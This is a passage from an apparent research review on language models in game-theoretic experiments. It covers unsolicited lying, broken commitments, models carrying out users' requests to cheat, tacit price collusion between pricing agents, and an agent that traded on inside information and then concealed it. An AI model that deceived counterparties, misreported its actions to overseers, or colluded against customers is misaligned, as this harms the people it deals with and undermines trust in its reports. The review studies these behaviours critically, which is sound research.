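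That conclusion needs some qualification, because the result was partly due to the hint. When the hint instead gave an impossible number of ranges, GPT-5.5 mostly followed it, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes gave the true equilibrium ranges, in 9% to 35% of messages. Playing the equilibrium would also have increased the models' losses. Against this statistical receiver and with b = 0.12, a sender that reveals everything has an average loss of 0.014, while one that reports only the equilibrium ranges loses about 0.050. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't show what models would do when being vague benefits the sender.

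### Lying about one's own move

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, gave models a clearer reason to lie. Without suggesting deception, they asked 18 models to choose between two options and then send the other player a message. The main game was Matching Pennies, in which the players' interests are opposed, so a model gains if its opponent believes a false message. Each model played each version 144 times.

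All 18 models misreported their choice in at least some versions. Eleven models misreported significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in a game where every payoff was zero. Misreporting was also significantly more common in 11 models when the message came before the opponent's choice and could still influence it. These comparisons suggest that many of the false messages were responses to the incentive rather than random mismatches. But they compare some gain with none, so they can't show whether a larger prize produces more lies.

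The highest rate of misreporting in Matching Pennies was about 50%, which is the equilibrium rate. A model that lies less often gives useful information to its opponent, who can win more than half the time by believing it. Most models were therefore more honest than self-interest predicts, but by very different amounts. Versions of Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small with reasoning training lied substantially more than their counterparts without it. Taylor and Bergen note that those versions also received more training overall.

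Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced misreporting in 8 of the 18 models and ended it in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still misreported fairly often. In Stag Hunt, where both players do best by coordinating, models announced the cooperative option and then chose the safe one in 244 trials, and did the reverse in 66. The safe choice may have been a hedge against the partner not cooperating.

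*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models broke announced commitments in 56.6% of scenarios. The study tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-shot games with three to five players. Each model saw every player's announcement and then chose its real action in private. In games with two options, models took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a commitment.

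The overall rate is a weaker measure of honesty than it seems. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had chosen to make, and the prompt told the models to maximise their outcome. The scenarios also covered every possible combination of announcements, including some that no sensible player would keep. In one game, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go, so if everyone has announced a visit, staying home is better for both the player and the group. In the public goods game, every profitable change of plan hurts the group, but a model that breaks its commitment may just be defecting as it would have done without an announcement.

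Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken commitments. For most of the models, the reasoning usually didn't acknowledge breaking the commitment. The researchers think this looks more like pursuing payoffs without reflection than deliberate deception. That is plausible, though a model may be less likely to mention a promise that somebody else wrote for it.

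### Lying on a user's behalf

A model may lie to raise its own score, possibly because the prompt gave it that goal, or because a user told it to, possibly with no stake in the outcome. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied the second case in 13 experiments, mostly with the die-roll task. Participants earned between 1 and 6 cents for each of ten rolls, depending on the number reported.

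In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program (not a language model). How they instructed the program made a large difference.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| **Reported the rolls themselves** | 95% |
| **Specified what to report for each roll** | about 75% |
| **Chose example data to train the program** | about 50% |
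| **Set a dial between accuracy and profit** | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that cheating feels less dishonest when people can set a dial towards profit instead of writing down a lie. The results were almost the same in a second experiment where people could choose whether to delegate.

For the language models, 390 other participants wrote instructions in their own words. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, whether the agent was a person or a machine. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents often reported honestly instead, even though the researchers paid them to follow the instructions.

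Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison using a tax task. Participants earned money from a sorting task and had to declare it, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95% of the equivalent requests in the die-roll task. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks. The researchers suggest that the models complied less often with the tax requests because a tax return evokes well-known ethical rules. The difference could also arise because the tax lie takes money from a charity, while the die-roll lie costs only the experimenter.

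These models also followed nearly all requests for honesty, so training more likely taught them to obey the user than to prefer cheating. Llama 3.3 behaved similarly in the ultimatum game, where it gave away its own share and protected the user's. A model's honesty when playing for itself is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse to lie for someone else.

Warnings reduced cheating, especially when they were specific. The researchers tested three warnings, placing each either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's instructions. An outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best across the four models. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under every version, while the newer models were harder to deter. All four models are now old, and later ones may respond differently.

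### Sustaining high prices

In the games so far, a single message or report decides the payoff, but a company that delegates pricing to a model needs it to make a long series of connected decisions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent worked for one firm, saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents could not message each other. The prompt listed maximising the user's long-run profit as their "TOP PRIORITY" and did not mention collusion.

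If the firms compete for a single period, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. Each unit costs 1. Putting these two prices into the demand formula that Fish and colleagues used gives the following profits per period:

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **You charge 1.92** | you 34, rival 34 | you 12, rival 37 |
| **You charge 1.47** | you 37, rival 12 | you 22, rival 22 |

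This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price means cooperating. GPT-4 agents kept prices above 1.47 under both main prompts. Their prices averaged about 1.69 over the last 50 periods when the prompt mentioned that undercutting the rival increases sales, and were considerably higher when it instead repeated the importance of profit. Fish and colleagues reran the profit prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, and each firm earned about 27 per period, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly profits.

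As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, high prices can be an equilibrium if the firms expect to keep competing, even if neither has any goodwill towards the other. With these figures, a firm whose rival charges 1.92 earns the most in one period by charging about 1.66, which gives it a profit of 41. If the rival would then charge 1.47 permanently, undercutting doesn't raise the firm's expected total profit as long as the chance of another period is at least about 0.4.

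The agents' notes suggest that fear of retaliation was part of the cause. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test this, Fish and colleagues reset games to an earlier point and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price cuts and increases over several periods, much as they would under a strategy of rewards and punishments.

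Some of this pricing does not look like well-calculated self-interest. GPT-4 agents sometimes charged more than 1.92, which is too high even for a cartel. Theory and experiments with people suggest that telling the agents earlier profit is always better than later profit should weaken collusion, but their average price stayed at about 1.69. Like the models that ignored the chance of another round in repeated dilemmas, these agents cooperated without responding to a feature that makes cooperation worthwhile. Basic incompetence at pricing is a less likely explanation for the high prices, because GPT-4 found a nearly optimal price within 100 periods in all three runs when it had the market to itself.

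Similar behaviour appears in other markets. In repeated auctions between two bidders who value an item equally, the one-period equilibrium is for both to bid its full value. GPT-4 agents often bid well below that value when the prompt pointed out that lower bids mean higher profits, so the seller received less. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply and divided the markets between them.

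### Who benefits from cooperation

The table of firms' profits leaves out customers. Raising both prices from 1.47 to 1.92 increases the firms' combined profit by about 23 per period, but customers lose about 39 in consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to buyers beyond the price they pay. Players who valued the total benefit to everyone affected would keep prices low.

Tacit price-fixing is therefore cooperation beyond the one-period equilibrium, but it doesn't benefit people overall. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, nobody outside the game is harmed, so a model that cares about people in general and a model that cooperates only with its counterpart can play identically, with the same high cooperation rate. The pricing game can distinguish them because the two motives lead to different prices.

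One model, Claude 2.1, did raise concerns about customers. It abandoned two of its three single-seller runs, and wrote in one refusal that its advice might manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers. GPT-4 told a user who asked about pricing help that it wouldn't help them collude with other sellers, but that answer poorly predicts how two GPT-4 agents behaved when they set prices and nobody mentioned collusion.

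### Running a simulated business

A real business also has suppliers to negotiate with, stock to order and cash to manage. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether an agent can run a simulated vending machine over a long run of roughly two thousand messages. Each task is easy, but performance often deteriorates as the run goes on. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests agents on running online shops, reports that Andon Labs' successor, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent.

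These benchmarks judge an agent by the money it accumulates, which measures competence much better than honesty. If an agent gets a discount from a supplier by inventing a rival offer, its balance rises just as it would after sensible stock planning. An agent that ends with little money may have been honest, or it may have lost track of its orders. Researchers can count the lies in the die-roll task because they know the true number, but in a simulated business they would have to check the agent's messages against its records.

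The simulations also lack a calculated equilibrium, so a high price could reflect collusion, a mistake about demand or a sensible response to costs. Vending-Bench's Arena version, which *AutoVend* (2026) describes as several agents competing with one machine each, comes closest to the pricing experiments. Sellers that avoided undercutting each other could all finish with higher balances, and the benchmark would count this as good performance even though the simulated customers would pay more.

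Some evidence of dishonesty in longer tasks comes from a simulated trading job. Köbis and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn in which language model agents sometimes traded on inside information without being told to. Taylor and Bergen add that models in that study could go on concealing the trade when asked to disclose it. As in Matching Pennies, the models deceived without being asked to, but here they were pursuing a profit goal that someone else had set.

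## Whether cooperation follows the payoffs or the wording

A model that calculates its choice from the payoffs, or that has a stable preference for fair outcomes, should make the same choice when only the wording changes. A model that has learned a stock answer to a famous game, or a habitual response to certain words, may choose differently. Researchers have tested this by keeping the payoffs fixed while changing the story, the labels, the language, the assigned role or the stated goal. They have also multiplied every payoff by a constant, which changes only the units.

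### Stories and layout

A player can have good reason to play differently when the story around a game changes. Friends expect to meet again and care how the other fares, so someone with social preferences might cooperate with a friend and defect against a rival firm even if both games have the same payoffs. If a model's play varies with the story, something other than the stated payoffs affects its choice, but the model isn't necessarily confused.

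*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) summarises an early experiment in which Lorè and Heydari had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four games. The players were described as friends, colleagues competing for a promotion, chief executives of two firms, or industry leaders discussing environmental commitments. The setting generally affected GPT-3.5's choices. It had little effect on GPT-4's choices except in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4 cooperated at the maximum rate between friends and at the minimum rate in the other three settings.

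*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that a friendly setting raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with a business one. It bases this estimate on reconstructed published rates rather than new experiments. Its three models, four games and two settings match Lorè and Heydari's, so the estimate is probably not independent evidence.

Newer models reacted less to the description of the game in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of copies of the same model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One prompt used the standard terms, another described the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, and a third described it in terms of risk and reward. Cooperation rates differed between the versions by at most 19 percentage points for GPT-5.2, about 9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and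 DeepSeek V3.2, and 3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. (Gemini's difference was not statistically significant.) The risk prompt was misleading because it called cooperation "safer", although a cooperator can end up with 0 and a defector always gets at least 1.

The layout of a single instruction, which told the models to maximise their long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play, mattered far more. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of decisions when the instruction was ordinary prose and in 23.0% when it was a bulleted list. Across prose, list and table layouts, the largest difference in cooperation was 78 percentage points for Claude, 36 for Gemini and 8 for DeepSeek. The wording of the layouts differed slightly, but the payoffs and the goal were the same, so neither a calculation nor a stable preference explains a change of this size.

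Wording had a larger effect in self-play for every model except DeepSeek, for which the effect was slightly smaller. Changing the prompt from prose to a list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 points against a copy of itself, compared with an average of 27 points against four fixed programs. If a wording makes both copies slightly more likely to defect, each defection can provoke another.

In the prose version, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time, even though it was instructed to exploit its opponent and the players knew that the game had ten rounds. It therefore defected in at most 18% of last rounds.

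Other studies replace the abstract game with a realistic story. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 490 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas based on risks from AI. In one, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Cooperation ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5, with an average of 47% across 15 models. The results show that some models cooperate even when the prompt doesn't label the action "cooperate". But many people would also recommend limiting autonomous weapons on other grounds, so a high rate may reflect a model's training on that subject more than its treatment of other players.

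### Roles and stated goals

An assigned role can completely outweigh the payoffs in a model's choices. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each copy made one choice, such as whether to produce cleanly or pollute, without seeing the others' choices.

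In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs made a polluting outcome an equilibrium. When the prompt described the motives of each role, the models almost never reached that outcome, even when it also included the full payoff table. When the prompt included the table but not the descriptions, the two Qwen models reached that outcome in 65% to 90% of runs. The Llama and Mistral models did not reach it under any condition.

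Removing the roles did not make Qwen maximise payoffs reliably, however. In the other 41 scenarios, a model that followed the payoffs should have chosen the clean outcome. But when the researchers removed the role descriptions and showed the payoffs, the larger Qwen model reached an equilibrium in only 16.6% of runs, down from 96.1%. The measure is strict because all four players have to choose correctly. If each did so independently 64% of the time, the group would succeed in only about 17% of runs. Even so, the result suggests that the role descriptions had been producing the equilibrium play in those scenarios.

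Researchers can also tell a model directly what to care about. In their prompts, Phelps and Russell described GPT-3.5 as selfish, competitive, cooperative or altruistic, then had it play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a one-shot dictator game. Its choices followed the descriptions to some extent, more clearly in the dictator game. They also summarise an experiment in which John Horton told GPT-3 models to care only about their own payoff, about fairness, or about the total payoff. The newer models' choices fitted the instruction, while the older models chose the same way regardless of it.

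A goal stated in the prompt doesn't have a consistent effect on later models either. In the study by Pal and colleagues, the instruction to maximise points stopped only three of the five models from opening with cooperation. In the study by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had a similar goal and still almost always cooperated under one layout. Obeying such an instruction shows that a model can change its play on request, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do by default.

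### Multiplying every payoff

If defecting is best for a self-interested player when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is also best when they are 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 0. Multiplying the payoffs doesn't change the best choice for the inequity-averse players in Fehr and Schmidt's model either, because their own payoffs and the gaps between players grow in proportion. But players who make random errors should defect more as the payoffs grow if they make fewer errors when they would lose more. So should players with a fixed dislike of betraying a partner, since a large enough gain will outweigh it.

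Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with 10,000 ten-round games between copies of five models. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation and stated the outcomes as penalties to minimise. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They called the actions Option A and Option B, announced the number of rounds, and told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

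The first two columns of the table give the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors. The last two give the cooperation rate under the cooperative description minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points.

| | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Effect of "cooperative", factors 0.01 and 0.1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
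| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Rescaling the penalties changed all five models' play by more than chance would explain. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more as the penalties grew from fractions to ordinary numbers, the opposite of what random error or a fixed dislike of betrayal would produce. Qwen cooperated slightly less. Most of the change happened at or below the original scale, and increasing the penalties further had no consistent effect. Numbers such as 0.02 are less common in text than 2, and models divide them into tokens differently, so part of the effect may come from the notation. Han and colleagues consider this possible but say they can't identify the cause with their design.

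The effect of the persona is even harder to reconcile with a stable preference. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Qwen's middling average is misleading because its cooperation rates under the two descriptions differed by 91 points, so it must have cooperated at least 91% of the time under one and at most 9% under the other.

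The word "cooperative" may have led to defection partly because of the interrogation story, in which a "cooperative" suspect could be one who cooperates with the police. That would not explain why the word's effect reversed in Claude and Gemini as the penalties grew.

Cooperation also varied with the language of the prompt, and the language that produced the most cooperation differed between models. Within each model, the effect of scaling was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English. Comparisons with Arabic and Chinese are less reliable because those prompts listed penalties but instructed the model to maximise its reward.

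Varying the dollar stakes in the ultimatum game tests the same principle, and most models' offers also changed with the stakes. But a larger sum of money could matter to someone who thinks about what it buys, whereas the penalties in this experiment have no unit.

### Replacing Cooperate and Defect

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos isolated the effect of the labels more cleanly. They had four open models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the models gave one-word answers. In the first prompt, the researchers named the game, said that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium but mutual cooperation is better for both, and told the model it was a rational agent trying to maximise its own total. They then changed the prompt step by step. The table gives the first player's cooperation rate.

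| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game named, equilibrium stated** | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Equilibrium not stated** | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| **Game not named** | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Game not named, payoffs doubled plus one** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| **Labels changed to Circle and Square** | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost every time when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. Changing the payoffs to 11, 7, 3 and 1, which preserves the equilibrium, made little difference. Their cooperation fell to between 36% and 52% when the actions were labeled Circle and Square. Each of these figures comes from three to five runs that varied considerably, but the drop is too large and too consistent across the three models to be due to chance.

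With the new labels, the model cooperated about half the time, as it would if it ignored the payoffs. A self-interested player would defect against a partner who cooperates about half the time regardless of what the player does. The model's choices had apparently depended on the original wording, and little else influenced them after the labels changed.

The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, is the clearest case of a model recognizing a named game. When the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, it defected almost every time, which is the textbook answer. When the same payoffs appeared as an unnamed task, it cooperated about half the time on average, with large differences between runs. It therefore seems to have been repeating that answer when it saw the game's name.

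The larger models' cooperation in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment could be a Nash equilibrium, because the prompt mentioned "many rounds" but no final one. The paper's description of it as a complete failure to play the equilibrium is therefore too strong. The larger models also defected almost every time against Llama-3-8B, which defects. If the word "Cooperate" alone had determined their choice, they would have kept cooperating. The models seem to have started according to the labels and then responded to their opponent's moves.

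### Forty-eight unfamiliar games

In the second experiment, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also removed the familiar payoffs. They generated 48 two-player games with random whole-number payoffs and actions named Circle and Square, and computed every equilibrium exactly. Six of the games were social dilemmas, in which each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

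| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in the six dilemmas** | 0% to 95% | 7% to 39% | 4% to 11% | 0% to 1% |
| **Share of the 48 games played close to an equilibrium** | 8% | 0% | 17% | 42% |

The larger models cooperated much less in the random dilemmas than in the named game. The games differ in their payoffs as well as their labels, because the random dilemmas have unequal payoffs for the two players and often a small gain from cooperating. In one, each player gets just one point more when both cooperate than when both defect. Gächter and colleagues found that people cooperate more when this gain is larger.

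The cooperation rates also appear to cover only one of the two players. In one dilemma, Llama-3-8B's rate is 0%, but the recorded distance from equilibrium implies that the copy of itself it played against cooperated about 69% of the time.

No model could play equilibria across all types of game. Qwen2.5-72B did well when both players had an action that was always better, but no model came near the equilibrium in the 12 games where each player has to randomise. This weakens the paper's main conclusion that particular words, rather than a lack of competence, suppress equilibrium play. The conclusion fits Qwen2.5-72B best, since it mostly chose the self-interested action in the neutral dilemmas. It does not fit Llama-3-70B, which did not play close to equilibrium in any of the 48 games, so there was little equilibrium play to suppress.

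### Reading the choice layer by layer

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside the models for the source of the cooperation. A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers representing the text so far. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a probability for each possible next token. A technique called the logit lens applies this conversion after every layer, which gives a rough estimate of which answer would be most probable if processing stopped there.

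For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, they averaged these readings over 50 prompts showing a history of mutual defection, counting only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect". The readings leaned towards "Defect" in the first 24 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose sharply, reaching 95% at the second-last layer, and fell to 39% at the last. They call the rise a cooperative override and the fall a correction. Two larger models showed a similar late rise but a smaller fall.

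| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest late reading for "Cooperate"** | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| **Reading after the last layer** | 39% | 82% | 59% |
| **Actual cooperation, one-word answers** | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| **Actual cooperation, reasoning first** | about 2% | about 0% | about 10% to 15% |

(The last row converts the paper's distances from equilibrium into approximate cooperation rates.)

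The final readings fit the one-word answers, because they are above 50% only for the two models that cooperated. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim instead that the readings rank the models in the same order as their play after step-by-step reasoning. This appears to be a mistake, because they describe Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but on their own scale 0 means constant defection and 2 means constant cooperation. Llama-3-70B therefore had the highest final reading but cooperated least after reasoning.

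The late swing depends on the words in the prompt. It appeared in all four versions that used Cooperate and Defect, but not in the Circle and Square version or in six of the random games. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95% of the time in one of those six, so a model can cooperate without the swing. When only the name of the game changed, the model's cooperation rose from 2% to about half, but the pattern of readings across the layers stayed the same.

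### Adjusting a single direction

A reading can show that internal activity accompanies a choice, but not that the activity causes the choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos therefore changed the activity directly. They had averaged Llama-3-8B's internal numbers at layer 22 over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracted one average from the other. The difference defines a direction, which is a pattern in which many of the numbers rise or fall together.

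Adding this pattern to the model's activity raised the probability of "Cooperate" from 39% to 97%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to below 1%. Large additions also turned the model's text into nonsense. The researchers instead set the pattern's strength at one layer and only at the last position in the prompt. As they increased the strength over twenty settings, the probability of "Cooperate" rose steadily from 0% to 93%, and the text stayed fluent.

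This is good evidence that the direction can control the model's answer, but it is less clear what the direction represents. When the researchers repeated the extraction on new prompts, they got a direction almost unrelated to the first. Fixing the strength of the new direction had much less effect, and the probability of "Cooperate" never rose above 51%.

Strengthening the original direction unexpectedly moved the model towards Hare in the Stag Hunt, where Stag is the cooperative choice and Hare the safe one. The direction may therefore represent something narrower than a general tendency to cooperate.

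### The same reading in a base model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also applied the logit lens to the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has had no instruction tuning, and found an even stronger lean towards cooperation than in the instruction-tuned version. The reading for "Cooperate" passed 60% by layer 13, peaked near 99% at layers 27 and 28, and never fell back. They conclude that the tendency comes from pre-training and that instruction tuning restrains it. They suggest that the model absorbed it from human text, whose tone is mostly cooperative.

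The comparison used an earlier protocol with prompts that nobody can regenerate exactly. Under that protocol, the instruction-tuned model peaked at about 80%, compared with 95% in the later version. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos think the contrast between the two models still holds, which is plausible because the difference between a complete correction and none is large. But a base model can prefer a word without deciding to help a partner. "Cooperate" was also the first option in the prompt, and in the neutral games the internal readings varied with which label came first. To separate these possibilities, researchers could give the label "Cooperate" to the selfish action and see whether the model still favours it. A later section covers other evidence on training stages, from comparisons of how models actually play.

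The internal evidence is also limited because all the interventions were on Llama-3-8B, the only one of the four models that defected in the named game. The internal measurements used prompts without the chat format that instruction-tuned models normally receive, so the results may not match what happens during play. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond to the wording differently.

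### High cooperation under neutral labels

Several newer models often cooperate even when the options aren't labeled Cooperate and Defect. When Pal and colleagues called the options L and R, four of the five models they tested always cooperated on the first move. One of them was Llama 3.3 70B. An earlier model of the same size and family, Llama-3-70B, cooperated only 52% of the time when the options were called Circle and Square. Affonso's most cooperative model also cooperated in most of its decisions, even though he assigned letters to the options at random. Han and colleagues found that Gemini chose the cooperative Option B at least 68% of the time at every payoff scale.

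High cooperation therefore does not require the words. They may still be enough to produce it in some models, and a fair comparison would give the same newer models both sets of labels. Neutral labels can also bias a model's choices, since L always stood for cooperation in Pal's prompts and B always did in Han's. Affonso assigned labels at random, which avoids this problem, so his rates are better evidence that cooperation can follow the structure of the game.

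### Recognising a famous game

Changing the labels doesn't stop a model from recognising the prisoner's dilemma. Han's prompt kept the interrogation story, and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 appear in many textbooks. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by leaving out the game's name and any mention of prison, and asking only for Blue or Yellow. A model could still identify the game from its payoffs.

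*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports the King's College London and Oxford tournaments, argues that the models reasoned instead of recalling memorised play. As evidence, it cites their different styles, their written explanations, and situations they faced that cannot have occurred in earlier competitions, especially against other language models.

None of this rules out recall. Tit-for-tat specifies a move for every possible history, so a model that had memorised the rule could apply it to an opponent it had never met. Two developers' models could also have learned different rules because they were trained differently. Gemini's shift towards defection when the game was likely to end soon is stronger evidence against recall, although the lesson that short games favour defection is also in the textbooks.

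*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) takes the opposite position. According to its title, observers cannot distinguish emergent behaviour from reproduced training text by the behaviour alone. Its appendix lists questions that test whether a model recognised a task as a coordination game and predicted that everyone would settle on one option. A model that can do both before play begins may simply be acting out the result it expects.

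That argument is strongest for well-known games played in the usual way. Recall helps less in unfamiliar games, such as the 48 random games, and the models did poorly on most of those.

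## Tests of whether models can work out the equilibrium

Weak strategic reasoning can explain cooperation only if the models fail to work out that defecting gives a higher payoff. The prisoner's dilemma can't show this by itself, because a model may cooperate either through miscalculation or out of kindness. Researchers therefore also test models in games where kindness has little to do with the answer, such as number-guessing contests, matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors, auctions and poker.

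Most of these games are harder than a one-shot dilemma, in which one choice always has the higher payoff. Players must predict what others will do in a guessing contest, choose randomly with the right probabilities in matching pennies, and make inferences about hidden cards in poker. A model could fail at all of these and still recognize that defection has the higher payoff in a one-shot dilemma.

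### Levels of reasoning

In the two-thirds-of-the-average game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists call a random choice level 0. A level 1 player thinks the others choose at random, expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A level 2 player expects the others to reason like level 1 players and picks 22, and further levels lead to 15, 10 and eventually 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone picks 0. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) illustrates level 1 with a player who expects everyone else to say 50 to 55 and therefore suggests about 35.

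Picking 0 usually loses against people, because most of them stop after a step or two of reasoning. If the others average 33, the winning number is about 22. A model that picks 22 may therefore be able to work out the equilibrium but predict that its opponents won't reach it.

In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2024) asked three standard models and three reasoning models for 100 answers to each of several versions of this game. They estimated the average number of reasoning steps behind the answers, assuming each player expects a mixture of opponents who take fewer steps.

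| | Two thirds, 11 players | Half, 11 players | Four thirds, 11 players | Two thirds, 2 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **OpenAI o1 (reasoning)** | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning)** | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash (reasoning)** | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
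| **People** | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. In the standard game, the confidence interval for people reaches 1.1, and the one for Claude 4 Sonnet runs from 0 to 4.2.

The third column suggests that recall accounts for part of the models' success. With a multiplier of four thirds, the same reasoning raises the guess from 50 to 67 to 89 to 100, and nearly all the estimates fall to zero. Kader and Lee think the models have mostly read about versions in which the numbers go down. Before each version, all six models had correctly answered questions about the best reply to given numbers, so they could do the arithmetic, but they didn't predict that others would do it too.

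The two-player version is the closest to a prisoner's dilemma, because a player doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do. With two players the lower number always wins, so 0 is never worse than any other choice. Only o1 played almost entirely like a fully rational player, and people also did badly. Models can therefore miss a choice that is best whatever the opponent does, at least when finding it takes some algebra and the game resembles a familiar one with a different answer.

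Depth of reasoning also varied between games. In one game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for, plus 20 more if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. People mostly ask for 18 or 17, two or three steps down from the safe choice of 20. Only the Gemini reasoning model matched them. The other five models, including o1, showed little reasoning beyond the first step, although all six had again answered the best-reply questions correctly.

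### Twenty-two models in thirteen games

*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimated reasoning levels for 22 models in 13 games. It used a statistical model that combines levels with random error and in which players at higher levels respond more sharply to the payoffs. The table gives some of the scores.

| | Competitive game | Dilemma-type game | Coordination with hidden information |
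|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI o1** | 4.7 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| **OpenAI o3-mini** | 1.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0.1 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| **GPT-4o** | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| **Granite 3.1 MoE (3B)** | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

The three reasoning models at the top of the table scored highest in most of the games. But o1 had the highest score in the competitive game and nearly the lowest in the prisoner's dilemma, where the small Granite model came first. In the dilemma, a high score mostly means that the model defected. Neither pure random error nor any reasoning level in this framework predicts cooperation above 50%, so a model that cooperates on purpose can get the same low score as one that picks at random. The dilemma scores therefore reflect both reasoning ability and inclination to cooperate, and o1's low score is weak evidence that it miscalculated.

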